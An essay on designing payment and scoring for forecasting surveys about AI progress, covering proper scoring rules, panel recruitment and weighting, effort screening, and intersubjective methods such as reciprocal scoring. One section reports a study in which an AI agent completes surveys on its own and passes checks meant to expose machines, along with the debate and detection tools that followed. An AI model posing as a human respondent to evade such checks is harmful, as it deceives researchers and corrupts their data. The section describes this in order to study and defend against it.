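Danz and colleagues cite several earlier laboratory studies as evidence that paid answers are better than unpaid ones, while Burdea and Woon read the literature as showing no difference in accuracy. Both cite the same 2015 paper by Trautmann and van de Kuilen. The two readings are largely compatible because "better" can mean something other than "more accurate". In the studies that Burdea and Woon describe, paid answers were no closer to the truth, but they better predicted what the participants themselves did.

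We would expect this pattern if payment brought people's reports closer to their beliefs without improving the beliefs themselves. It could also arise if participants who had thought about a paid answer felt they should act consistently with it. Either way, the argument for a stake is stronger for an organiser who wants to know what the public believes about AI than for one who only wants accurate forecasts.

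### Whether a bigger stake would help

Raising the stake might get more people to think, but under the quadratic rule it can also make them more cautious, as it did in Armantier and Treich's experiment in Burkina Faso. Burdea and Woon cite the version published in 2013 for the more specific result that steeper incentives reduce this caution only for people with decreasing relative risk aversion.

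Relative risk aversion describes how large a share of a gamble's value a person would give up to avoid the risk. If that share stays the same as all the sums grow, as it does with the driver's square-root utility function, the size of the stake doesn't affect her report. If the share fell instead, a larger stake would bring her report closer to her 80% belief. If it rose, a larger stake would move her report further away, which fits what happened in Burkina Faso. An organiser rarely knows which of these cases applies to a respondent.

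In theory, a larger prize shouldn't make anyone more cautious under the binarized rule. Burdea and Woon think it plausible that a larger prize would lead fewer people to answer 50%, but they tested only one prize size.

Asking for less detail is a cheaper way to strengthen the incentive. Danz and colleagues suggest that an organiser who doesn't need an exact probability could ask only whether it is above or below a cut-off. For example, the driver could choose between $10 if robot taxis reach 1% of trips and a 50% chance of $10 whatever happens. If she thinks the probability of reaching 1% is 80%, choosing the 50% chance would cost her $3 on average. Under the quadratic rule with the same $10, answering 50% would cost her only 90 cents on average.

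The organiser then learns only that the driver's belief is above 50%, and the incentive is weak for anyone whose belief is close to the cut-off. But if the organiser gives each respondent a random cut-off, such as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, the organiser can estimate what share of the whole group is above each one. This would work well in a large public survey, where nobody needs to know what the driver in particular believes, but it is less useful for a small panel of experts.

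### Choosing the sums

An organiser should first set a flat fee high enough to cover the time respondents will need, including the time to read about the payment. Otherwise adding a stake can lower respondents' hourly pay, as it did for the online participants who had to study the binarized rule.

Whether to add a stake depends on the questions. Burdea and Woon say complicated payments may not be worth the trouble when people already know what they think or can easily work it out. They recommend the binarized rule for unfamiliar subjects. Few members of the public are likely to have a settled view on when AI will reach a given FrontierMath score, so it is reasonable to try a stake for questions about AI milestones. But the 2026 results are a good reason to test the stake before relying on it.

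For a five-question public survey, a sensible starting point would be LEAP's $8 fee plus a bonus of up to $10 under the quadratic rule for one question chosen at random, for a maximum of $18 a person. A 20-point misreport on any one question would cost the respondent 8 cents on average, so the organiser shouldn't expect the bonus to deter anyone with a strong reason to misreport. The bonus would mainly show respondents that accuracy matters and get some of them to think again before they answer 50%.

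For experts, $10 is trivial compared with a fee of $166.67, so the organiser would probably do better to spend the money on recruiting more experts or on asking the same ones to explain their forecasts.

### Explaining the rule

For most respondents, one sentence is enough: "You can expect to earn the most by giving the probability you really believe." Under the binarized rule, the organiser can say that an honest answer gives the best chance of winning the prize. The screen where people answer should not show the payoffs for different answers.

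A respondent who wants to know more can read a description without figures. Danz and colleagues used one in which the computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 100. If the event happens, the respondent wins if her answer is higher than the smaller number. If it doesn't happen, she wins if her answer is lower than the larger number. If she answers 80%, both numbers exceed 80 in 4% of draws, so she has a 96% chance of winning if the event happens. Both fall below 80 in 64% of draws, so she has a 36% chance if it doesn't. This method gives her the same chances as the binarized rule without showing her a squared error.

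A reasonable objection to saying so little is that a respondent who doesn't know the incentives can't respond to them, so her honesty depends on her trust in the organiser. Danz and colleagues are also uncomfortable with hiding the mechanism. But the organiser can put the full formula on a separate page for anyone who wants it. In Danz and colleagues' experiment, students who got no details could ask for them at the end, and only one of 60 did.

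The sentence reassuring respondents that they will do best by reporting what they believe also has to be true. An organiser who gives a large prize to the top few forecasters can't honestly include it.

Superforecasters and many experts already know how a Brier score works, so withholding the figures from them would achieve little. A better idea is to give them a calculator where the respondent enters the probability she believes and sees what she can expect to earn from every possible answer. In Pittsburgh, the students who did best on a test of reflective thinking made the fewest false reports when they had the calculator.

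### Piloting on known probabilities

Before asking about AI, the organiser can run a pilot on questions with known answers to find out how the payment affects responses. One group should receive only a flat fee, a condition the Pittsburgh experiment lacked. Three more groups could have the same stake but different explanations. One would get a single sentence, another a verbal description and the third the full payoffs. The organiser should assign people to groups at random and keep the expected pay the same across groups.

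The simplest questions state the probability and ask respondents to report it. Most should use chances such as 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%, because a pull toward 50% can't show up when the right answer is 50%. With 60 people in each group and ten questions each, as in Pittsburgh, the organiser could reliably detect a difference as large as that between 41.5% and 21.7%. Detecting a 5-point difference would take a much bigger pilot.

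The next questions should take some thought. Lehmann used the UK National Lottery, which draws six numbers out of 59. The chance that a particular number comes up is about 10%, and the chance that at least one of the six is 10 or lower is about 69%. Respondents will get some of these wrong because they can't calculate the probability, but that should affect all the groups equally. Real draws also let the organiser rehearse settlement and payment within days.

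Finally, the pilot should include some unfamiliar factual statements, like the one about coal and solar jobs, because questions with stated chances can't show whether a stake makes people think harder about what they believe. If the groups with a stake report the stated chances no more accurately than the flat-fee group, and answer 50% to the factual statements just as often, the organiser should drop the stake and use the money to raise the fee.

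## Recruiting and screening paid respondents

Raising the fee also changes who answers, because the same sum means more to some people than to others. For someone who fills in online surveys for a living, $8 for half an hour is ordinary pay. A researcher at an AI company might earn $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour. LEAP pays experts slightly less than that hourly rate for a survey of typical length, so money alone probably won't persuade her to take part. She is more likely to join because she enjoys forecasting or wants policymakers to hear her view of AI, and people with those motives may expect different things from AI than their colleagues do.

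LEAP's recruitment figures suggest that interest matters more than money.

| Group | People on LEAP's list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Superforecasters | 67 | 60 | 90% |

Policy specialists were three times as likely to take part as experts in industry, although all the experts got the same offer. Confidentiality rules at AI companies or out-of-date contact details may explain some of the difference. Superforecasters joined at more than ten times the experts' rate for half the fee. They had already volunteered for forecasting tournaments, so the organisers were inviting people who like to forecast.

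The imbalance in opinions is harder to see than the imbalance in jobs. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else. Employees of the top AI laboratories were only about 0.4 times as likely to respond as other invitees. The figure of 2.4 may be a little too high because Murphy and colleagues counted people who identify with effective altruism as having ties to it, and invitees who never replied had less opportunity to say that they did.

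LEAP also asked its experts to recommend others, which produced 172 more invitations. People tend to recommend colleagues who think like them, so the organisers asked each expert for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

### What reweighting corrects

An organiser can partly correct an unbalanced panel by counting some answers more than others. Suppose 100 experts respond, 28 of them with ties to effective altruism, and people with such ties were 14% of those invited. Each of the 28 gets a weight of 14/28 = 0.5, and each of the other 72 gets a weight of 86/72, or about 1.19. If the first group gives a milestone a 60% chance on average and the second gives it 40%, the overall averages are

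- 0.28 × 60% + 0.72 × 40% = 45.6% without weights;
- 0.14 × 60% + 0.86 × 40% = 42.8% with weights.

Suppose that only one in ten of the invitees without ties replied, and that the rest would have said 30% on average. The true average for that group is then 31%. Even if the respondents with ties were typical of their group, the average for everyone invited would be about 35%. Reweighting moved the estimate only about a quarter of the way from 45.6% to that figure, and the organiser could not tell this from the answers.

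LEAP weighted its respondents to balance seven traits: experience, age, gender, continent, education, ties to effective altruism and work at a top laboratory. It used raking, a standard method in opinion polling, in which the organiser adjusts the weights to match one trait at a time. Matching the second trait slightly upsets the match on the first, so the organiser repeats the adjustments until the weights settle. In the first survey, raking cut the weighted share of respondents with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12% and raised the share from top laboratories from 8% to 16%, so each laboratory employee counted about twice. The average age rose from 37 to 40, the same as among invitees.

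LEAP also gave each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight. This was a judgment about whose opinion should count, since nobody can say what share of "AI experts" are economists. Policy specialists were 16% of invitees and 34% of respondents, so their influence depends a good deal on this weighting.

Weighting the experts' forecasts typically left the median unchanged, and the largest change was 0.38 of a standard deviation. Reweighting can only change a result if the groups it rebalances gave different forecasts, so the small changes show that experts with different recorded traits gave similar ones. The changes would have been just as small if, within every group, the people most excited about AI had replied and the sceptics had not, so they don't rule out this kind of response bias.

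An organiser could test whether reluctant invitees think differently from eager ones by offering a random part of the list a much higher fee, say $500 instead of $167. If more people accept and the forecasts stay the same, the two groups probably don't think very differently. If the forecasts move, the organiser learns in which direction the lower-paid panel was biased.

For its public panel, LEAP invited about 2,600 people from CloudResearch Connect, a website for paid research, who had been highly engaged in earlier projects that lasted several weeks. It later sought out Republicans over 50 and people without a college degree, and it weighted the roughly 1,400 respondents by age, gender, race, income, education and party to match the American population. These weights can't correct for the selection that happened before the invitations, which left the panel more interested in surveys and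 more familiar with AI than people who have never heard of CloudResearch.

Panels also lose members. The number of experts who completed a LEAP survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second, and by another 4% in the third. In that third round, the loss was 7.2% among policy specialists and 1.7% among economists. If those who leave find the questions silly, a panel can drift towards one view of AI without anyone changing their mind.

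### Screening for effort

A flat fee attracts some people who want to finish as quickly as possible. LEAP excluded respondents who both averaged less than 15 minutes per survey and averaged fewer than ten words per written explanation. Over the first three rounds, this removed 2 experts (0.5%) and 35 members of the public (2.5%).

Speed alone would have been a poor test. The survey's clock stops when a respondent leaves the page, even to do research, so a diligent person can look fast. Some experts also finish early because they skip questions for good reasons. But excluding only respondents who meet both conditions makes the screen easy to pass. Someone who spends four minutes on the survey and pastes in long paragraphs from a chatbot gets through. LEAP also awards prizes for the best explanations, which gives respondents a reason to submit polished text even if they didn't write it.

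Murphy and colleagues therefore checked the public's answers in another way, using earlier forecasts that 832 of the public respondents had made on 24 short-term questions, such as Meta's closing share price on a given day. They split these respondents into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, and compared the two groups on 68 forecasts about AI. The groups were statistically indistinguishable on 50% of these forecasts, while the more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. So careless or confused respondents don't seem to have pushed the public's forecasts consistently in one direction. Past accuracy is a better screen than response time, although it is available only for people who have forecast before.

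### Panellists with inside information

Some experts may have inside information about the questions they are asked to forecast. Of LEAP's 76 industry respondents, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Suppose one of them has seen an unreleased model score 80% on FrontierMath when the best published score is 60%. An honest forecast would give her an easy advantage in competing for accuracy prizes, and it might reveal her employer's secret. LEAP's panellists can skip such questions, and several have.

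Waiving is fair to the other panellists and to the employer, but it removes the best-informed answers. The laboratory employees who still answer haven't seen the new model, and reweighting doubles the weight of each answer they give. A few waivers will barely move the median of 339 experts, but they matter more if the organiser reports a separate figure for laboratory staff, since 8% of the panel is only about 27 people.

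Waivers can also reveal who has inside information. If six people from one company decline a question about next month's benchmark results, a reader may guess why. An organiser should therefore publish only the total number of waivers for each question. Respondents who waive a question should still receive the full flat fee, so that they don't lose money by being honest about inside information.

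### Looking up the answer

Far more respondents can look up an answer than have inside information, and paying for accuracy encourages them to do so. *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs* (Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect in a representative online survey of 3,696 people in Germany. All earned about 70 cents for taking part, and a random half could earn about 50% more if their estimate was roughly right.

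One question asked how much German public schools spend per pupil each year. The right answer was €7,400, and most people guessed far too low. The bonus raised the share of roughly right answers from 37% to 50%. But the additional roughly right answers clustered at €6,000, €6,300, €6,500 and €6,700, which were among the top results on Google. The number of people who gave one of the top results rose from 50 to 277.

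In the next year's survey, Grewenig and colleagues offered no bonus but told a random half of respondents that they could search the internet for this question. The effects were much the same.

| Increase, in percentage points | Bonus for accuracy | Permission to search |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly right answers | 13 | 9 |
| Answers within 10% of the truth | 4 | 5 |
| Answers that match a top Google result | 12 | 9 |

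The bonus didn't improve accuracy on a second topic, the average earnings of people with and without a degree, which were hard to find online. People offered the bonus did spend about 20 seconds longer on the question. If they had been withholding better estimates, or could have reached them with slightly more thought, the bonus should have improved some of their answers. In another survey, asking people to be as accurate as possible, without a bonus, didn't improve their answers about school spending either.

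Grewenig and colleagues first concluded that these results support asking without payment. In the version published in 2022, they describe a trade-off between more effort and more searching, which seems fairer because a researcher may want the effort.

Looking up the answer online improves a forecast but spoils a measure of existing belief. Someone who thinks schools spend €500 per pupil may vote for higher spending because of it, and a researcher who wants to explain that vote needs to record the €500 belief, not the €6,500 figure from Google. When Grewenig and colleagues asked again about two weeks later, without a bonus for accuracy, people from the bonus group were still 11 percentage points more likely to be roughly right. If a panel pays for accuracy every month, its members will gradually come to know more than the public they represent.

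LEAP gives every respondent recent figures on the question page to improve forecasts, which also makes differences between answers depend less on who looked up the data. But respondents who start from the same figure may make the same mistake, and Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that such shared errors could reduce the benefit of averaging many opinions.

### Language models as hidden respondents

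Respondents can now ask a chatbot for a probability as easily as they can search for a fact, or have it complete the whole survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys on its own and got past logic puzzles, tests of whether a respondent follows instructions, and trick questions designed to expose a machine. Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025) quotes the abstract, which reports a 99.8% success rate. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person.

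Westwood's study shows what an agent can do when given a survey, but not that agents already fill paid panels. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that an agent would also have to build a credible account history and get past the checks that panel companies run on devices and behaviour across many surveys. They also object that nobody can reproduce the result because Westwood withheld his code. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, which sells access to survey respondents, and another has advised it.

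Prolific also paid for the main evidence that the problem is still small. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a 2026 preprint led by Prolific's Andrew Gordon examined about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. Its detection tool flagged fewer than 1% as probably not written by a human. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Burdea and Woon ran their experiment, the tool flagged about 16% of 400 responses. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests old-fashioned scripts more than chatbots.

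In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. With so few cases, the true rate of either error could be over 2%. The handful of flags at the 12 companies could therefore all be mistakes, but the tool might miss agents built to evade it. Westwood declined to join the study and objects that outsiders can't test the tool. The participants had high approval ratings, so the result is weak evidence about panels that accept anyone.

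For now, people may be a bigger source of bad data than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an industry of people in other countries who buy Mechanical Turk accounts and answer surveys, often with little English. LEAP's public panel is fairly well protected against them because its members had already worked on long projects, but a new poll that advertises $8 to anyone lacks that protection.

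Under a flat fee, a cheat earns as much from random answers as from careful ones, and an organiser can spot the random answers. When pay depends on accuracy, a cheat earns more by submitting a good AI model's forecasts. Gordon's team found that chatbots outperformed humans on nearly all its measures of quality, so an organiser who keeps the most attentive and accurate respondents may be selecting chatbots over people.

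### Whose probability is recorded

The more common case is probably a real person who gets help. Suppose the driver believes there is a 70% chance that robot taxis will reach 1% of trips. She asks a chatbot, which gives 35%, and she enters 35%. The organiser can't tell from this answer why she entered it. She may have changed her mind and now believe 35%, in which case the payment rule has worked as intended. Or she may still believe 70% and have copied the number to save trouble, which costs her about $1.20 on average with $10 at stake under the quadratic rule. A respondent who had no belief to begin with loses nothing by copying.

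Copying does the most harm when answers are averaged. If 100 respondents each have an independent error of about 20 points, averaging reduces the error to about 2 points. But if they all also rely on a model that is 10 points too high, the average stays 10 points too high however many people the organiser recruits. Written explanations may not reveal the problem, since people use models for those too. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) studies this practice and how it makes answers more alike.

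One option is to forbid respondents from using outside help. A ban suits a survey of existing beliefs, and it works better with a flat fee, because a respondent who isn't paid for accuracy gains less by breaking it. Blocking copy and paste won't enforce the ban, since respondents can still read a number off a phone. In a poll that pays for accuracy, a ban relies on respondents' honesty, and those who comply earn less than those who don't.

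Another option is to allow help and record it. The organiser asks whether the respondent used a model, which one, and what probability it gave, and promises that the answer won't affect her pay. People do admit to getting help, at least in part. When Grewenig and colleagues gave permission to search, the share who said they had searched rose by 14 percentage points, and these reports correlated fairly well with the Google answers (0.64). An organiser can also put each question to the popular models before the poll opens and later check whether respondents' answers cluster around the models' answers. Round numbers such as 70% will match by chance, so the organiser needs to compare the rate of matches with the rate among people who had no reason to ask a model.

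The third option is to ask twice. The driver gives a quick answer for a flat fee, then consults whatever she likes and gives a second answer. If she says 70% and then 40%, the organiser has both her existing belief and her best forecast. The stake applies only to the second answer, because a stake on the first would encourage her to consult the chatbot before giving it. She may be reluctant to move far from her first answer, so the organiser should ask a random group only the second question and compare the answers.

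For a public poll about AI, asking twice is worth the extra minute. Experts read about AI for a living and many use models in their work, so it makes more sense to let them use help and record it. The two-answer design becomes less useful in a permanent panel, because a member who looked something up last year already knows it when she gives her first answer this year. An organiser who wants the public's unprepared opinion each year needs to recruit some new people each time.

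## Paying for answers that cannot be checked

The driver can earn money for her second answer only because the organiser will know in early 2028 whether robot taxis reached 1% of trips. Many questions about AI have no such date. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116, when hardly any of the respondents will be alive to be paid. Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction. Other questions depend on judgement, so people in 2030 may agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether AI progress has been rapid.

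Some questions can never be settled because they concern something that didn't happen. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, wanted to know how many lives a federal mask mandate would save during the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked for a forecast of deaths as things stood, and for another that assumed the mandate began at once and nothing else changed. The difference between the two is the estimated effect, but only one of the forecasts can ever be checked. Simply asking for forecasts with and without a mandate would be misleading, because a government is more likely to impose one when deaths are rising. A forecaster may therefore expect more deaths with a mandate even if she thinks masks work.

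A small chance that each answer will be checked is sometimes enough to reward honest forecasts. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment methods and notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper even if the organiser applies it only with some fixed probability. An organiser who asks whether ten studies would replicate can therefore repeat one study chosen at random and pay according to the forecasts for that study, while still giving respondents a reason to answer honestly about all ten.

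The chance that a question is settled in time for payment must not depend on its answer. Suppose an organiser asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, will exist by 2100. The organiser promises to pay in 2035 if the answer is known by then. Only a yes can be known by 2035, so every respondent maximises their expected payment by reporting 100%.

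When there is no outcome to check answers against, the organiser can score them against other respondents' answers, which is called intersubjective scoring. The simplest version pays two people if they agree. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used this rule in a 2004 computer game in which two players scored points if they gave a picture the same label. The weakness is that it rewards common knowledge and gives people a reason to hide anything beyond it. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should still write "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

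Researchers have designed better methods in which honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. This guarantee is weaker than that of the quadratic rule, under which the driver maximises her expected payment by being honest whatever other people do.

### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. She earns points for an accurate prediction and for choosing an answer that proves more common than people predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people choose when the prediction was 25%. The points for an answer are the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share, so this one would earn ln(50/25), or 0.69. (Prelec's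 formula uses the geometric average.)

Suppose the question is whether machines will be able to do every occupation by 2100. Before forming their opinions, all the panellists think it equally likely that 70% or 30% of the panel will lean towards yes. A panellist who then leans towards yes treats her opinion as evidence that it is common, so she now gives the 70% case a 70% chance. She predicts that 58% of the panel will answer yes, while people who lean towards no predict 42%. If everyone else is honest, her answer earns the following points.

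| Her answer | If 70% lean towards yes | If 30% lean towards yes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.28 | −0.43 |
| No | −0.43 | 0.28 |

She can expect 0.07 points from answering yes and −0.22 from answering no. She thinks people who disagree with her underestimate how common her opinion is, so she expects her answer to be more common than the average prediction.

The panel could also agree to say "yes" whatever its members believe. If all 100 of them do so and predict that 99% will say "yes", the answer is about as common as predicted and the predictions are nearly perfect. Everyone scores about zero, and a member who switches to "no" gains nothing. If both kinds of points count equally, the points that members of an honest panel gain for their answers offset the points they lose on their predictions. An honest panel therefore also averages zero, so its members get the same average pay for answers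 that take more thought.

The method needs a large panel whose members start from the same view of what others are likely to think, but Lehmann points to published data in which people start from very different views. The method also works only for multiple-choice questions, so an organiser who wanted a probability would have to offer ranges, such as 0–20%.

Prelec suggested that organisers assure respondents that honesty earns the most, without explaining the scoring. As Lehmann points out, most experiments on the method have therefore tested the assurance instead of the scoring. The assurance seems to work. In one experiment, Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would donate to charity. Those who had to give the money away donated 44%. Those who answered hypothetically said 77% if they hadn't heard the assurance and 47% if they had.

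The assurance may be false, because honesty earns the most only if the other respondents are honest and share the same starting view, which an organiser can't promise. Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments gives better evidence for the scoring itself. Respondents heard no assurance but saw their points after each question. They had to say which names they recognised, and as the survey went on they claimed to recognise fewer of the names the researchers had made up.

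### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues propose dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and paying each person more the closer they come to predicting the other group's median answer. This works for probabilities and quantities, and the organiser can pay as soon as the poll closes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends the method for forecasts about threats to humanity, where organisers would otherwise wait decades to learn who was right.

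To explain the incentives, Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Agreeing on 0 is an equilibrium, as is agreeing on 100 million, because anyone who departs from the shared answer loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling and that anyone who does it will reach 500 million, they can win only by doing it too.

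With two groups, honest reporting is an equilibrium if each person's research gives her an independent, unbiased estimate and she has no other information. Her best guess at the truth is then also her best guess at the other group's median.

This is no longer true if she knows something the other group doesn't. Suppose an AI lab employee has seen an unpublished result and believes there is a 60% chance of some milestone by 2060. If she expects the other group's median to be 30%, she should answer 30%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

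That calculation is reasonable for their example, an article in an obscure language, but not for a laboratory secret. If the other team has nobody from the laboratory, all 50 people will miss it. Even if one of them knows the secret, she has to persuade enough of her teammates to move the median.

A published figure also makes it easy for both groups to agree on a wrong answer. LEAP publishes its results, so if it repeated a question under reciprocal scoring, panellists could copy last year's median. They would all earn the full reward, and the organiser might conclude that expert opinion had barely changed. Friends in opposite groups can also agree on their answers in advance. Karger and colleagues recommend keeping group membership anonymous and using more than two groups.

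### Testing reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the method's accuracy on questions whose answers would be known within a month. In June 2021, people recruited through Prolific forecast ten quantities for 30 June, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, vaccinations, oil prices, the stock market and the weather. For each quantity, they gave the values they thought the true figure had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The researchers analysed forecasts from 1,284 participants, after excluding people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers.

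Every participant received $5 and was randomly assigned to one of three groups. Each group had five $100 prizes, or about $1 a person. In the control group, the winners were drawn at random. In the Brier group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes, and in the reciprocal group, to those whose forecasts were closest to the answers of a panel of superforecasters.

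| | Control | Brier | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 433 | 423 | 428 |
| Median error | −0.34 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Mean error | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Median time, in minutes | 37 | 41 | 44 |
| Median number of sources per question | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.35 |

The errors are for people's middle forecasts and are measured in standard deviations from the control group's mean error. Lower is better. The control group's median error is below zero because a few very inaccurate forecasts raised its mean.

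Both accuracy groups beat the control group, and the small difference between their medians could easily be due to chance. But with groups this size, the study could have missed a difference more than half as large as the improvement over the control group. Measured by the mean, the reciprocal scoring group improved on the control group by only about two-thirds as much as the Brier group did.

The comparison with the control group is useful evidence that small stakes can work. The average prize was the same in all three groups, so the improvement came from making the prizes depend on accuracy. But the money itself may not have mattered. The control group heard nothing about accuracy, and no group was asked to be accurate without being offered a prize for it.

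On a second measure, which used all five forecasts for each question, the reciprocal group did significantly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61). This result is hard to interpret because the measure penalises people for admitting uncertainty. Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who forecasts temperatures of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees when the outcome is 75. The measure adds up the squared errors, which come to 1,125. Someone who answered 80 five times would score only 125, despite claiming to be certain of a wrong answer. The reciprocal group may have scored worse because it was less accurate or because it gave wider ranges.

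A more serious objection from Lehmann is that the participants predicted the answers of a separate panel of 17 superforecasters, whereas the method requires them to predict each other's. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the outcomes, so the participants could reasonably expect the panel to be close to the truth, and they had no way to coordinate with it. In a poll about 2100, the outcomes would come too late to reward such a panel for accuracy.

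In a second study, in August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method as they had designed it. Two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted each other's forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They also forecast deaths without any new policy, which could be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people, almost three times as many, had died by the end of September. Close agreement between the teams therefore did not ensure that their forecasts were accurate.

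After that tournament, 19 of the forecasters completed an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven put the average gap between their beliefs and their reports at 15%. This is fairly reassuring, but the respondents had a reputation for careful forecasting.

### Scoring against the crowd

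An organiser can also keep everyone in one group and score each forecast against the crowd's average. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested this on data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found it competitive with scoring against outcomes when there were few questions. Like WOMAC, this method reduces the role of luck in a forecaster's score. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* uses simulations to identify when the crowd is a more reliable standard than one outcome.

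According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, such scores identify good forecasters almost as well as real results do, so they are useful for choosing a panel quickly. Paying people by them is riskier, because people who know they'll be paid for resembling the crowd have a reason to imitate it.

The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published an experiment that compares Bayesian truth serum, reciprocal scoring and choice matching. The closest later evidence is a 2025 experiment by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events. Lehmann reports that scoring against the crowd produced more accurate forecasts than simply asking did, and worked about as well as the Brier score.

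### Choice matching

Jakša Cvitanić and colleagues proposed choice matching in 2019 as a more intuitive alternative to the Bayesian truth serum. The organiser pairs a multiple-choice question whose answer can't be checked with a second question whose answer can. Each respondent's pay depends partly on her own accuracy on the second question and partly on the average accuracy on it of those who gave the same answer as her to the first.

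Suppose the organiser asks the driver whether machines will be able to do every occupation by 2100, and then asks for the probability that robot taxis will reach 1% of trips in 2027. Half of her pay comes from her own payment under the quadratic rule with $10 at stake, and half from the average payment of the others who gave the same answer as she did about 2100. She believes the answer about 2100 is yes, and she gives robot taxis an 80% chance. She expects the others who say yes about 2100 to report 80% for robot taxis, and those who say no to report 40%.

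She expects a report of 80% to earn $8.40 on average and a report of 40% to earn $6.80. Saying no about 2100 would therefore cost her 80 cents, half the $1.60 difference. Answering honestly about 2100 is an equilibrium if everyone expects people who share their view of 2100 to make the best forecasts about robot taxis.

Suppose a mechanic also gives robot taxis an 80% chance, but thinks machines will never be able to do every job. The method pays him 80 cents more to answer yes to the question about 2100. If everyone who is optimistic about robot taxis says yes and everyone who is pessimistic says no, nobody can earn more by switching answers, whatever they believe about 2100. The organiser would then learn only what people think about robot taxis, even from the question about full automation.

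Finding a suitable second question is hard. Ewa Zawojska and Michał Krawczyk asked Warsaw residents how much they would pay for new solar panels and, as the second question, how much of a sum of money they would give to reforestation. According to Lehmann, only 54% of people expected the two answers to rise together, and 25% expected one to fall as the other rose. Choice matching raised the average amount people said they would pay for the panels, but nobody knows whether the higher average was closer to the truth. The respondents also said they understood the survey less well.

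An organiser who can't find a good second question can ask respondents to predict how others will answer the first. The organiser can score these predictions as soon as the survey closes. But this method again requires people with different opinions to make different predictions about the panel.

### When respondents learn the game

Respondents in a repeated poll can learn that agreeing with each other is easier than answering honestly. Lehmann describes an experiment by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues (2014) on peer prediction, an earlier method that rewards people for answers that help predict someone else's. Each worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk received a private signal, was asked to report it, and saw what each combination of reports would earn. The task ran for many rounds, and workers quickly settled on dishonest answers that paid better. Workers who received a fixed payment were more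 honest.

That experiment was a hard test for the method, since the payoffs were easy to exploit and telling the truth took no effort. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues found more encouraging results when information took effort to get. They asked people to guess which of two boxes a marble came from, and let them see more marbles if they did extra work. People who bet on other participants' answers did more of this work than people paid a flat fee, but less than people who bet on the correct box. Those who gathered more information guessed better.

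For a monthly panel on AI, these results favour paying for accuracy on questions that will settle within a year or two and paying a flat fee for answers to long-term ones. If the organiser wants to try reciprocal scoring on the long-term questions, a random half of the panel should answer them without it. The organiser should worry if members of the scored half agree with each other much more closely than members of the other half do but give no better reasons.

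### LEAP's question about rapid progress

In LEAP's first round, Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. Because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest, LEAP asked its panel to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one then.

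The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's November 2025 announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

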